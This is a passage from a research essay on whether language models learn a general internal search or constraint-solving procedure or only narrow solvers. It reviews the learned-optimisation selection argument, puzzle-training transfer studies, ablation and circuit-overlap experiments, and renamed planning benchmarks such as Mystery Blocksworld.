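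Human solving times can't settle this, because they don't measure how many steps depend on one another. Matching the problems by that number would be more informative. Astra answered chains of up to ten lookups perfectly. If it failed on Sudoku cells that follow from only three or four eliminations, a shortage of layers would be unlikely to explain the failure, and the case for separate solvers would be much stronger.

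## Whether training favours a general solver, and whether it could be aimed at one

Narrow solvers are the simplest explanation of Astra's scores, but a shared solver could also have produced them. Researchers can also consider which kind of solver training is more likely to produce. The main argument for a general solver dates from 2019, before most of the evidence about language models, and capable critics have disputed it. Developers might also try to produce one deliberately through their choice of problems, rewards or architecture.

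### The selection argument

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known version of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a network an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is also an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights. Training can therefore find good answers in advance and store the results as finely tuned rules of thumb, or it can produce a network that searches for good answers when given a problem.

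Wentworth extended the argument in 2022 to search that is retargetable. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Training favours compact procedures, meaning ones that take few weights to specify.
2. A model that meets varied problems has to be general to do well on them.
3. Search is a compact way of being general.
4. Search often breaks a problem into subproblems, which favours a search procedure that accepts any goal.

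If all four premises hold, training on varied enough problems should tend to produce a general solver. Each premise has some support, but most are weaker for a single forward pass than they are in general.

### Short procedures and fast ones

Wentworth supports the first premise with a counting argument. If a procedure needs only some of a network's weights, the others can take many different values without changing the result. More settings of the weights therefore implement a compact procedure than a long one, so training is more likely to find a compact one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long, complicated maze. A general method for solving mazes can be described more briefly than a list of every turn in that maze. With enough pressure towards short descriptions, training on one maze might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze.

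Ivan Vendrov, who debated the point with Wentworth in 2022, objected that a short program can take an enormous amount of time to run. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, so they readily write a search with a simple objective. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps, favours weights that make the best use of a fixed amount of computation per answer. Using some of that computation for search leaves less for a better set of rules of thumb.

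Hubinger and colleagues had already conceded part of this, since they expected a penalty on program length to favour search but a penalty on running time to work against it. A transformer's fixed number of layers severely limits running time. It also weakens the claim about length, because an ordinary transformer needs a new copy of any subroutine that has to run again within a pass, so a search loop that is short as a program needs a long description in the weights. The objection is much weaker against a procedure that runs once and in parallel, such as a single round of propagation.

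The human brain is the usual example of a general problem-solver produced by a selection process. But evolution selects DNA, which determines the brain's structure only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that this favours a compact design. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so the analogy gives the first premise only weak support.

### How much variety search needs

For the second premise, Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose training has P bits of optimisation to spend, and the problems fall into N types that each need a completely different approach. Producing a network that can do x bits of search on each new problem costs f(x) bits. Training spends the rest on tuning the network for the N types, and each type gets an equal share. The total for each type is

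(P − f(x)) / N + x,

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this as large as possible. Tuning has to be divided among the types and search does not, so search wins when there are enough types.

With invented values of P = 20,000 and f(x) = 50x², the best choices are:

| Types of problem | Bits from search | Bits from tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 199.5 | 200.5 |
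| 1,000 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Hubinger and colleagues say the model makes many questionable simplifications, and two of them matter a lot for language models. They mention in a footnote that x has a maximum because a network has limited computing power. If a fixed number of layers limited x to 5 in this example, tuning would still supply about 9 of the 14 bits at 2,000 types. Adding more types would raise the share that comes from search only by reducing what tuning contributes, so the network would get worse.

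The model also assumes that different types of problem have nothing in common, but real problems overlap a great deal. For example, a rule of thumb for arithmetic is useful for budgets, recipes and physics. A large collection of overlapping heuristics and narrow solvers may therefore be good enough, even for very varied text. Hubinger and colleagues thought tuned heuristics were the more likely result for many models of the time, because developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it once.

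They were more confident about chess, suggesting that a network that played well without a hand-coded search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela's policy network does look ahead, so they were at least partly right, although nobody has shown that it builds a search tree. Language models are a harder test of the premise because their training data is far more varied. Hanna and Ameisen found only piecemeal planning in them, which suggests that variety alone has not been enough to produce a general solver, at least in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

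*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model, suggests that more variety in reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to end up reasoning about how to get reward, even if it rarely did so at first. Variety might favour a general solver in the same way, because a solver would also be useful in many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such claims. But reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally, so variety doesn't explain how a solver would first arise.

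### The price of search

The disagreement over the third premise is partly about what "search" means. Vendrov uses the word for processes that evaluate many candidates before returning the best one, and thinks that people solving a problem may directly evaluate only a few dozen. Wentworth counts their planning as search anyway, because it can take almost any goal as input. Vendrov's objection that search requires too much computation is strongest against brute force. Wentworth answers that general methods for producing heuristics, such as problem relaxation, greatly reduce the computation needed. This is true, but solving a relaxed problem and then using the result on the full one takes several sequential steps, and a forward pass has room for few extra steps.

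Vendrov also made an exception for problems with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. No shortcut works there, so search is efficient compared with the alternatives, and a preference for simple procedures could lead training to favour it. Evidence has since supported this exception. Researchers have found the clearest internal solvers in networks trained on Sokoban levels and randomly labelled graphs, where memorised answers and surface patterns are of little use. Most text is full of regularities, so a language model probably contains narrow solvers for problems where shortcuts fail and rules of thumb for everything else.

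Training on human writing may instead favour a general solver. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system that predicts people has to reason about how they pursue their goals, and that it could then use the same machinery for its own problems. This applies to language models more than to almost any other network, because text records people planning and solving problems. The argument is a reasonable guess, but no experiment covered so far has isolated the effect.

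*Searching for Search* raises a different difficulty: learned search might not resemble any textbook algorithm. Transformers often seem to form a draft answer in their early layers and refine it in later ones. A network could use the draft to find out which constraints matter, then use those constraints to improve the draft. Researchers also don't know what form a goal would take inside the network or how it would steer the process. Failing to find a search tree is therefore only weak evidence against the third premise. The essay also allows that transformers may contain only a large bag of heuristics.

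### Subproblems inside a pass

Wentworth's fourth premise depends on it being useful to apply a search procedure to its own subproblems. A network can encode this more compactly with one procedure that takes any subgoal as input than with a separate procedure for each subgoal. *Searching for Search* adds that a network with separate modules is easier to train. If one module holds the goal and another searches, gradient descent can change one with less risk of breaking the other.

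Inside a transformer, this works better when the subproblems are independent. A layer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so it can work on several such subproblems at once. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-searching network did this when it climbed from several nodes in parallel. But if one subproblem needs the answer to another, it has to be solved in later layers, which have their own weights. This limit mostly disappears when a model reasons in writing. The premise therefore supports a reusable procedure that works through text more strongly than one that completes a solution in a single pass.

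Training may fail to find a procedure even if that procedure would score very well. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. In the star-graph experiments, for example, training on deeper graphs alone failed to find a method that the models were able to carry out. The selection argument is about which procedure would do best, so at most it makes a general solver plausible.

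### What deliberate training could improve

Developers can deliberately try to train a solver by choosing problems that reward partial versions of it, showing the model worked solutions, rewarding correct answers or changing the architecture. Any of these methods could give the model a better narrow solver, which would help only with problems like those in training. These methods could also improve its written search, which would help with unrelated problems as long as the model can write out its reasoning. A general internal solver would help with unrelated problems even when the model has to answer immediately.

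Varying the difficulty of the problems is the easiest of these options. Small networks trained on a mix of depths could trace much longer paths than those trained at a single depth. The order of difficulty can matter too. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. The model reached 94.3% with all difficulties mixed together and 97.3% when training went from easy to hard. Resetting parts of the training process at each new level as well raised this to 99.7%. Both results show that difficulty affects whether a model learns a method, but each covers only one family of problems.

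### A SAT experiment with and without backtracking

Most written solutions leave out the mistakes their authors made. In *Project Aletheia* (January 2026), Dixit, Liang and Telang tested whether examples of mistakes and repairs would teach a small model to backtrack. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt SAT problems by proposing values, checking the clauses, writing a conflict marker when one failed, and undoing earlier choices. A standard SAT program confirmed that 496 of the 500 attempts ended in a correct solution, but it did not check the steps in between.

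The team then made a second version of these 496 solutions with the backtracking removed, so that each seemed to lead straight to the same answer. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen-2.5-7B on each version, with identical settings and one pass through the data, and gave both copies 40 new problems. The copy trained with backtracking wrote a conflict marker and revised its values on two of the problems, while the copy trained without it did so on none.

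Matching the training sets usefully keeps the problems and final answers the same. But the effect is tiny. If two such events were scattered at random over the 80 answers, both would fall in the backtracking group about a quarter of the time. The measure also favours that group, because an answer counted only if it contained the conflict marker, which the control copy had not seen in training. The control data may also still contain the failed guesses, because the script that produced it, as printed, removes only the text between the conflict marker and the next proposal.

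Dixit and colleagues don't report how many problems either copy solved, so the experiment can't show that backtracking helped. In the one example they print, the model sets a variable to false because of the first constraint, finds that the second constraint fails, and switches the variable to true, which appears to violate the first. They describe the study as a demonstration of feasibility and acknowledge that backtracking was rare, the data set was small and they tested only SAT.

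Training on solver traces can work well with far more data, as the SAT models of Pan, Ganesh and colleagues and the Sudoku network of Shah and colleagues show. But in both cases the training produced a narrow solver that relies on the steps it writes out.

### From puzzles to other problems

Reinforcement learning on puzzles gives a better test of generality, because researchers can train a model on one kind of problem and test it on another. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base separately on maths, science, knights-and-knaves and a mixture of 36 kinds of puzzle. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on four constraint puzzles, first with worked solutions from a stronger model and then with reinforcement learning. The table gives some of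 their results, along with those of Li and colleagues for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 36 kinds of puzzle | MATH500 (maths) | 40.2% | 58.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | 36 kinds of puzzle | Knights and knaves | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Knights and knaves | 36 kinds of puzzle | 2.8% | 6.2% |
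| Li and colleagues | Knights and knaves | MATH500 | 69.0% | 73.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Knights and knaves | Zebra puzzles | 31.5% | 17.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Logic grids | Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) | 24.4% | 2.5% |
| Maniparambil and colleagues | Four constraint puzzles | OlymMATH-Hard (maths), best of 32 tries | 16.0% | 36.0% |

Transfer to maths is common, but it is weak evidence for a shared solver, because almost any training improved maths in experiments by Yang and colleagues. Training on science questions raised MATH500 scores by 20.8 percentage points, compared with 18.2 for puzzles and 25.7 for maths itself. They suspect that the model had already learned a lot of maths in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning on any subject helps bring it out.

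*REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically checked reasoning tasks, reports a similar result. Training on games improved algebra performance by 21.8%, although performance on the games stopped improving early. Training on logic improved performance on graph problems by 9.1%. The paper presents these gains as strong evidence of transferable reasoning. Broad habits such as working step by step may well transfer, but a model that makes little progress on games is unlikely to have learned a game solver that it then uses for algebra.

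Some of the gains come from learning how to present an answer. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.3% on zebra puzzles. Training it on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised this to 30.7%, and training it on programming tasks instead raised it to 31.2%. When Li and colleagues put a different template around the prompt, the zebra score of the model trained on knights-and-knaves fell to 0.6%. The template doesn't change the puzzles, so raw improvements on these tests are a poor measure of what solver a model has.

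Transfer between different logic puzzles is more relevant, and it is weak or even negative. Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised the instruction-tuned model's score on them from 10.1% to 99.1% but cut its zebra puzzle score by nearly half. Training on logic grids improved performance on zebra puzzles, which have almost the same form, but sharply lowered the Countdown score. Li and colleagues attribute that drop to overfitting to the grids' fixed format, since the score rose early in training before it fell.

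Yang and colleagues also trained models on two subjects in succession. A model trained on the puzzle mixture and then on knights-and-knaves puzzles scored 1.1 points lower on knights-and-knaves than a model trained on those puzzles alone. If the mixture had built a solver that also suits knights-and-knaves, the first model should have had an advantage. Training on knights-and-knaves first changed the final score on the mixture by only 0.1 points. These results show no sign of a solver that works for both subjects, but they compare final accuracy, so earlier training might still have made learning faster.

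### More written search, then less

The strongest positive result comes from Maniparambil and colleagues, whose training used no maths problems at any stage. The table shows a doubling in the problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, its accuracy on OlymMATH-Hard rose only from 1.5% to 3.2%, so although the model could solve more problems after training, it still solved them rarely.

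To track the change, they trained a classifier to label passages of written reasoning as, for example, computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. Before the model was trained on the worked puzzle solutions, its answers to the hard maths problems contained about 2.8 labelled passages each, with almost no hypotheses or backtracking. Afterwards, they contained 19.6 each, including 2.0 hypotheses and 0.4 cases of backtracking. The share of problems solved in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 23%.

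Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score further, to 29%, but cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The team attributes this to the model getting better at recognising the right approach to the training puzzles, so that exploring alternatives seldom helped. They then added a small bonus for correct solutions whose reasoning was improbable under the earlier model. This brought back much of the exploration and raised the score to 36%.

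Exploration probably accounts for only part of that last gain. The team looked at answers to the 16 problems that only the model with the bonus solved, searching for characteristic sequences of trying and abandoning an approach. These sequences were much more common in successful answers (3 of 24) than in failures (8 of 488), but the other 21 successes didn't contain them. The seven-point difference could also be partly due to chance, since the test has only 100 problems.

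This is evidence that practice on constraint puzzles can improve written search in an unrelated subject. It doesn't show whether anything changed inside a single forward pass. A model that writes less backtracking while solving more puzzles could have learned better rules of thumb, or it could be doing more of the search internally. Having the model answer unseen puzzles and maths problems without writing out its reasoning would help distinguish these explanations, but the study measured only answers given after long written reasoning.

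More varied training tasks might encourage more general methods, but they don't guarantee them. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) reports that models learned more slowly from tasks composed of several simpler ones than from the simple tasks alone, but improved more on other tests. In *LegoEnv* (2026), however, training a 27-billion-parameter model on 1,516 tool-use environments did not significantly improve its score on the test tasks, which went from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%, even though its reward on the training tasks kept rising.

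### Pretraining with rewards

Han, Pari and colleagues argue in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) that these methods come too late, because next-token prediction teaches models to exploit correlations in text and later reinforcement learning can't easily undo this. They propose starting with reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, such as logic games with randomly generated rules. These tasks would use a much smaller set of tokens than natural language, because a model that starts from random weights would almost never hit on a correct answer by producing random words. The tasks would get harder over time, and the model would learn language afterwards.

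Han and colleagues take AlphaZero as their model. It learned Go entirely by playing against itself and surpassed AlphaGo, which had started by imitating human games. They repeated the comparison on a 9 × 9 board. An agent trained only by reward won every game against one that imitated expert play. Against agents that had imitated experts and then trained with rewards, it won 66% or 92% of games, depending on how strongly a penalty kept those agents close to their original play. Han and colleagues acknowledge that both approaches could reach the same level with unlimited training and no penalty. The experiment shows that imitation can restrict later learning, but it tested only narrow game players.

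They also ran a small test on Qwen 1.5B, a pretrained language model, which had to choose the vector at right angles to a given one. The original model got 89% of new questions right. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 93%, while training on questions and answers before reinforcement learning lowered it to 80%. The model trained on answers first had learned to answer immediately, and reinforcement learning didn't get it to write out steps again. This is a useful warning about training on bare answers, but reinforcement learning alone added only four points, and both trained models had been through ordinary pretraining.

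*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports the emphasis on the early stages. In its controlled experiments with synthetic tasks, later training genuinely improved reasoning only if pretraining had already established the basic operations. This doesn't imply that pretraining has to use rewards.

Moving the solver from puzzles to language would be the hardest part. Han and colleagues suggest keeping the middle layers of the trained network and fitting new input and output layers. They cite a 2024 study by Zhong and Andreas, in which transformers with random middle layers learned tasks such as modular arithmetic when only their embedding layers were trained. That result makes the plan more plausible, but it also means that the transferred layers would have to do clearly better than random ones before anyone could conclude that they contain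 a reusable solver. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of pretraining would be expensive and that skills from badly chosen synthetic tasks might not carry over to language.

### Repeating layers

Adding recurrence most directly addresses the obstacles inside a forward pass. Hubinger and colleagues expected networks that can save and reuse intermediate results to be more likely to learn search, because they have more time to finish a computation. Repeating layers also lets a network store the steps of a loop once instead of copying them across layers. When Davis and colleagues trained their Sudoku system without the repetition, its accuracy fell by about half.

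Giving a model more room to search doesn't make its search general. Cheng and Zhang's latent model trained only on graph problems and learned a loop for those, and Huginn's repeated layers did not make it good at maths without written reasoning. To get a general internal solver, a developer would probably have to train a model with repeated layers on varied problems that have no shared shortcut, and reward it for answers it gives without writing out the steps. Astra combines limited recurrence with training for general use, but its results without written reasoning are still very uneven.

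## How the cases compare, and what results would confirm or refute a general solver

Anyone who tried to train a general solver would need a way to tell whether the training had worked, and the same checks apply to models that already exist. A general solver's results should affect the model's output. It should accept new goals, serve unrelated families of problems and cope with rules that were not in its training data. One would also expect it to work in rounds and revise its guesses, although a solver with strong enough propagation rules could do without guessing. The six bodies of evidence compare as follows:

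| Evidence | Causally used | Iterates and revises | Retargetable | Shared across problem families | Works on unfamiliar constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Sokoban networks | Yes | Yes in Sokoban, not shown in chess | Within Sokoban | No test possible | No |
| Path-finding in graphs | Yes in small networks, untested in large ones | Iterates, no revision found | Yes, any start and goal | Untested | New graphs, same rule |
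| Sudoku and logic puzzles | Yes, for one step of propagation | In writing or with an outside program | New puzzles, fixed goal | Untested | Yes, in writing |
| Rhyming couplets | In some models | Not shown | Partly, to a new rhyme | Mostly separate components | Untested |
| Models that reason in hidden vectors | In some graph models | Iterates, revision doubtful | Within graph problems | Untested | Untested |
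| Frontier models without written reasoning | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, judging by their answers | Unknown | Sometimes |

Most of the causal evidence comes from small networks, while the evidence of breadth comes from large ones. A computation is easiest to trace when the network is small and the task is so narrow that researchers know the intermediate results in advance. But if a network was trained on only one task, researchers can't test whether it uses the same components for another. The frontier models in the last row can handle many kinds of problem, but only their developers can examine their activations. Most entries in the "shared" column therefore reflect missing experiments rather than negative results. Rhyme is the exception, because Gemma-2-9B relies on different heads for rhymes and for choosing between "a" and "an". But neither task needs much search, so a model with a general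 solver could do both without using it.

Clear revision appears only in systems with some kind of loop, such as the recurrent Sokoban network and models that write out their reasoning. In a single pass through an ordinary transformer, researchers have found methods that work in parallel, such as path merging or checking every row and column of a Sudoku at once. So if a language model has a general solver that fits into one pass, that solver is more likely to be a shared way of applying constraints than a complete search with backtracking.

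### Ablating the same components on different problems

If ablating one set of components impaired performance on unrelated families of problems but spared the recall of facts, that would be good evidence for a general solver. Damage limited to the family on which researchers had found the components would count against one.

Suppose researchers study an open-weight model with 1,000 attention heads. They give it graph-colouring problems with three colours and ask which colour a particular node must have, with the answer as the first token. Using activation patching, they find 30 heads that largely determine the answer. They ablate those heads and test the model on new colouring problems, on scheduling problems with three time slots, on copying a rule from the prompt, and on recall of facts. As a control, they ablate 30 random heads from the same layers. All the numbers in this table are invented:

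| Task | Intact model | Heads belong to a general solver | Heads belong to a colouring solver | Heads read the rules in the prompt | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 80% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 78% |
| Scheduling | 80% | 38% | 78% | 38% | 78% |
| Copying a rule | 96% | 94% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| Recall of facts | 90% | 89% | 89% | 88% | 89% |

Guessing among three options gives 33%, so at 35% accuracy the model has almost completely lost the ability to solve colouring problems. If the heads belong to a general solver, scheduling accuracy falls by 42 points, nearly as much as the 45 points for colouring. If they belong to a narrow solver, it falls by only two points, the same as with random heads.

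Recall can't distinguish a general solver from heads that read the rules, because a question such as "What is the capital of France?" contains almost nothing for those heads to read. The copying task can distinguish them because it requires the model to find a rule in the prompt but not to reason with it.

A timetable whose only rule is that certain meetings can't share a slot is a graph-colouring problem with slots instead of colours, so a narrow colouring solver could handle it. The scheduling problems should therefore depend on other kinds of rule, such as one that puts the budget meeting immediately before the hiring meeting. The researchers should also run the experiment in reverse, starting with heads identified using scheduling problems.

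Real results would probably be less clear-cut. If scheduling fell to 60%, for example, the two families might share some of the machinery for applying rules and have separate machinery for the rest.

### Existing studies of shared components

A circuit is a small set of model components that produces a particular behaviour. Merullo and colleagues (2024) compared two circuits in GPT-2 Medium. One completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". The other names the colour of an object listed in the prompt. The two circuits shared 78% of their attention heads. Other teams found that related tasks, such as continuing different kinds of sequence, also share components. The researchers interpreted the overlap as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm.

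In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether that conclusion follows. They used five models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they found the 10% of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered most. They then kept the components that were in this top 10% for at least half of the task's examples.

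Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a different method of finding the circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. Even addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common, used largely the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Tasks normally share components at this level of detail, so finding that scheduling and colouring use the same heads and blocks would not confirm a general solver. Ablating the shared components also impairs recall, since the science questions depend on knowledge.

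Li and Subramani got the opposite result when they examined individual neurons. Ablating a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than ablating another task's. But the important neurons varied between examples, and those that recurred made up only about 4% of the total in a typical example. A test with neurons is therefore better at detecting separate solvers but could easily miss a shared one.

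A few studies have compared reasoning with recall more directly. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), disabling the components linked to recall lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%, while disabling those linked to reasoning lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. The reasoning test consisted of linguistic puzzles, so it can't show whether the same components serve other kinds of problem. The model also kept most of its ability to solve the puzzles after the reasoning components were disabled.

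*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The team gave five models, with between 4 and 30 billion parameters, a list of facts and if-then rules and had them write out a deduction. At each step, a model must choose a premise, decide whether to add another, and choose a rule. To find the heads behind these decisions, the team used activation patching on prompts that differed in a single fact or rule. When they ablated these heads, about 3% of the total, the models made almost no correct deductions on these problems. On two established logic tests, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, phi-4's accuracy fell to 35% and 41%, which is close to chance, though its answers were still in the right format. Ablating the same number of random heads had little effect.

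The results hold for several data sets and prompt formats, so these heads do more than recognise one style of problem. But all the problems were of one kind, deduction from stated rules. Ablating the heads also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though much less. The natural next step would be to test the ablated models on scheduling and route-finding.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for heads that control the overall strategy. They changed the order of deductions in the prompt's worked examples from breadth-first to another order, and found heads that responded to the change. These heads had a weaker and less consistent effect across models than the heads for single decisions. The models therefore seem to have identifiable machinery for taking a step, but there is less evidence of machinery that directs a search.

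### How a shared component can look like a solver

Some of the damage in that experiment may have come from impairing the model's ability to read the prompt. The ablated heads included those that collect facts and rules from the prompt, and in one printed example the model could no longer use the information given. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that removing all the reading heads together leaves too few backups, which would also explain why MMLU scores fell. An experimenter could mistake such heads for a general solver, because almost every reasoning problem requires reading the prompt.

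A shared answer format can cause the same mistake. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares a symbolic task with a version in ordinary language and finds that some components affect both. Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so these components may be involved in shared reasoning or only in producing the answer. In the invented experiment, researchers could avoid this problem by asking for a colour in one task and a time in the other, and by adding an easy task for each answer format.

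Reasoning tasks may also be more fragile than other tasks. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed whole groups of components from two models that combine attention with a recurrent pathway. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell to 0% in nearly every case, whichever group was removed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell truths from common misconceptions, most drops were under 6%. Someone who tried only one of these ablations could conclude that the removed group was a module needed for reasoning but not for factual knowledge. But a maths problem requires many correct steps, and an error in any one can spoil the answer, so general damage hurts maths far more than a factual choice. The control task therefore needs to be as fragile as the reasoning problems, such as a long copying task in which every word has to be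 right.

Some models are too sensitive to ablation for the test to be useful. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted attention heads by their apparent role in logic problems. In Qwen3 models, ablating these heads did far more damage than ablating other heads. In Mistral, ablating either group caused a sharp drop in performance, so the result is weak evidence about what the chosen heads do.

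### How an experiment can miss a solver

A solver might also exist and survive ablation. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that several heads read the same information, so the others can largely make up for the loss of a few. Larger models probably have more spare components, which *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests as a reason that performance declines more gradually when heads are removed from a 14-billion-parameter model. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) tried to sort attention heads by function and found that some functions depended on a few distinct heads, while others were spread widely across the model. Ablating a small part of a widely spread solver might have little effect on any problem.

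It is also hard to know how much overlap to expect. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task, measuring overlap as the fraction of all connections in either circuit that appear in both. The average overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. On a task that required Qwen2.5-7B to track which items belong together, a circuit found on one version reproduced 39% of the model's behaviour on another version, while that version's own circuit reproduced 93%. If rewording one task can change the circuit this much, a modest overlap between the circuits for scheduling and colouring doesn't show that a model has separate solvers for them.

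The choice of method can affect circuit overlap more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani's two methods found circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while one of those methods found circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. An ablation's effect is more informative than a count of shared components, and researchers should compare it with the same ablation's effect on reworded versions of the original problems.

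An unfamiliar algorithm would be even harder to detect. If a network refined a draft solution instead of following textbook steps, experimenters could use patching to show that certain activations matter but might not recognise what those activations do.

### Moving a goal from one problem to another

Ablation shows which problems depend on a set of components. To test whether a model can redirect those components to a new goal, researchers could copy the activations that represent the goal from one run into another. For example, two prompts could describe the same meetings and rules, with one asking for the earliest possible finish and the other for the latest possible start. After the copy, a model with a retargetable solver should produce a timetable that suits the new goal and still follows every rule.

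A general solver should respond the same way in other domains. Researchers could take the representation of "use as few as possible" from a prompt about meeting rooms and insert it into a prompt about train routes, in place of a different goal. If the model then chose the route with the fewest changes, and the swap also worked for packing problems and puzzles, separate narrow solvers would be a much less plausible explanation.

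The case for a general solver would be weaker if each domain needed its own intervention, or if the model's answers matched the new goal but broke the rules. Something like the second result happened with rhymes, where the inserted word often ended the line even though it did not rhyme. Interventions have also redirected the Sokoban agent to a longer route, but only within the one game it was trained to play.

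A failed transplant would be weaker evidence than a successful one. A solver that breaks problems into smaller ones has to hold several goals at once. If the experimenters replaced a subgoal, or replaced the overall goal after the model had already used it, the answer might not change even if the model had a general solver. They would first need to check that the same transplant works between two prompts in a single domain, and then try different layers and positions.

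### Renamed planning problems

A model's errors can also help show whether it solves problems by search or relies on familiarity. If it searches, it should make more errors on problems that need more search, and changing the names in a problem should make little difference. If it relies on familiarity, changing the names should cause many more errors, but it should still do well on familiar problems that need a lot of search. Researchers can measure the amount of search a problem needs by counting how many guesses a standard solver has to undo.

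Mystery Blocksworld was an early test of this kind. In the original Blocksworld, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving one block at a time. The mystery version renames the actions and relations but keeps the logic, so every plan for one version is a plan for the other. Even the largest models solved almost none of the renamed problems, and *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, cites this as some of the strongest evidence that language models could not reason generally.

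The essay also notes that the renaming made the prompts unnecessarily hard to understand. Some versions used English words oddly, so that one object could "feast" another, and others used random strings that people would also struggle to read. A model could fail to understand such a prompt even if it had a solver. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) instead uses neutral labels, such as "act3" for stacking a block, which at least don't suggest a wrong meaning.

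Models that reason at length have since changed the picture. The essay's author later added that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did much better on both versions, and that this should count significantly in favour of general reasoning. Wizwand's *Planning on Mystery Blocksworld*, an online leaderboard, lists these scores from April 2026:

| Model | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% |
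| o4-mini | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10.3% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what the best current models can do. The most useful comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, because R1 writes a long chain of thought and V3 does not. The gap between their scores suggests that much of the progress came from search written out in the chain of thought.

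A score on renamed problems is more informative when compared with a score on the originals. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports both for problems from a 2023 planning competition. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the original problems and none of the renamed ones. GPT-5 solved 205 and 152, so it kept about three quarters of its score. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did only modestly worse on renamed problems, but it used many more reasoning tokens on them and sometimes reached the 65,536-token limit. Familiar names therefore still greatly reduce how much reasoning a model does, even when they have little effect on whether it finds a plan.

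These results rule out the idea that the models only recall plans for familiar problems. They fit either a general solver that works through text or a narrow planning solver that doesn't depend on names. All the problems are written in the same formal planning language, which lists the actions and when each is allowed, so renaming tests only one kind of unfamiliarity. Problems with new kinds of rules would be a harder test. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) concluded that models succeeded on standard planning tasks but failed on constraint satisfaction problems, though newer models have since solved unfamiliar Sudoku layouts almost without error.

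Researchers also have to separate how much search a puzzle needs from how long its solution is. GPT-5 solved only 34% of the Sokoban corridors in the same paper, but a corridor offers few choices, so the model may have lost its place in a long plan rather than failed to search. Conversely, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) mentions valid plans of up to 1,194 steps from frontier models on standard tasks. A long Blocksworld plan may need very little search, however, because one can always put every block on the table and then build the stacks from the bottom up.

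That paper also shows how to translate Blocksworld into a series of star-graph problems. Researchers could therefore present the same problem as blocks, as renamed blocks and as a graph. Asking for only the first move, without written reasoning, would test a single forward pass. If the model uses a general solver, its errors should rise with the depth of the problem at a similar rate in all three versions. An unfamiliar version might be somewhat harder at every depth, because the model has to translate it into a form the solver can use. A model that managed six steps with blocks but only two with a graph would more likely have separate methods.

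### Training gains in the same components

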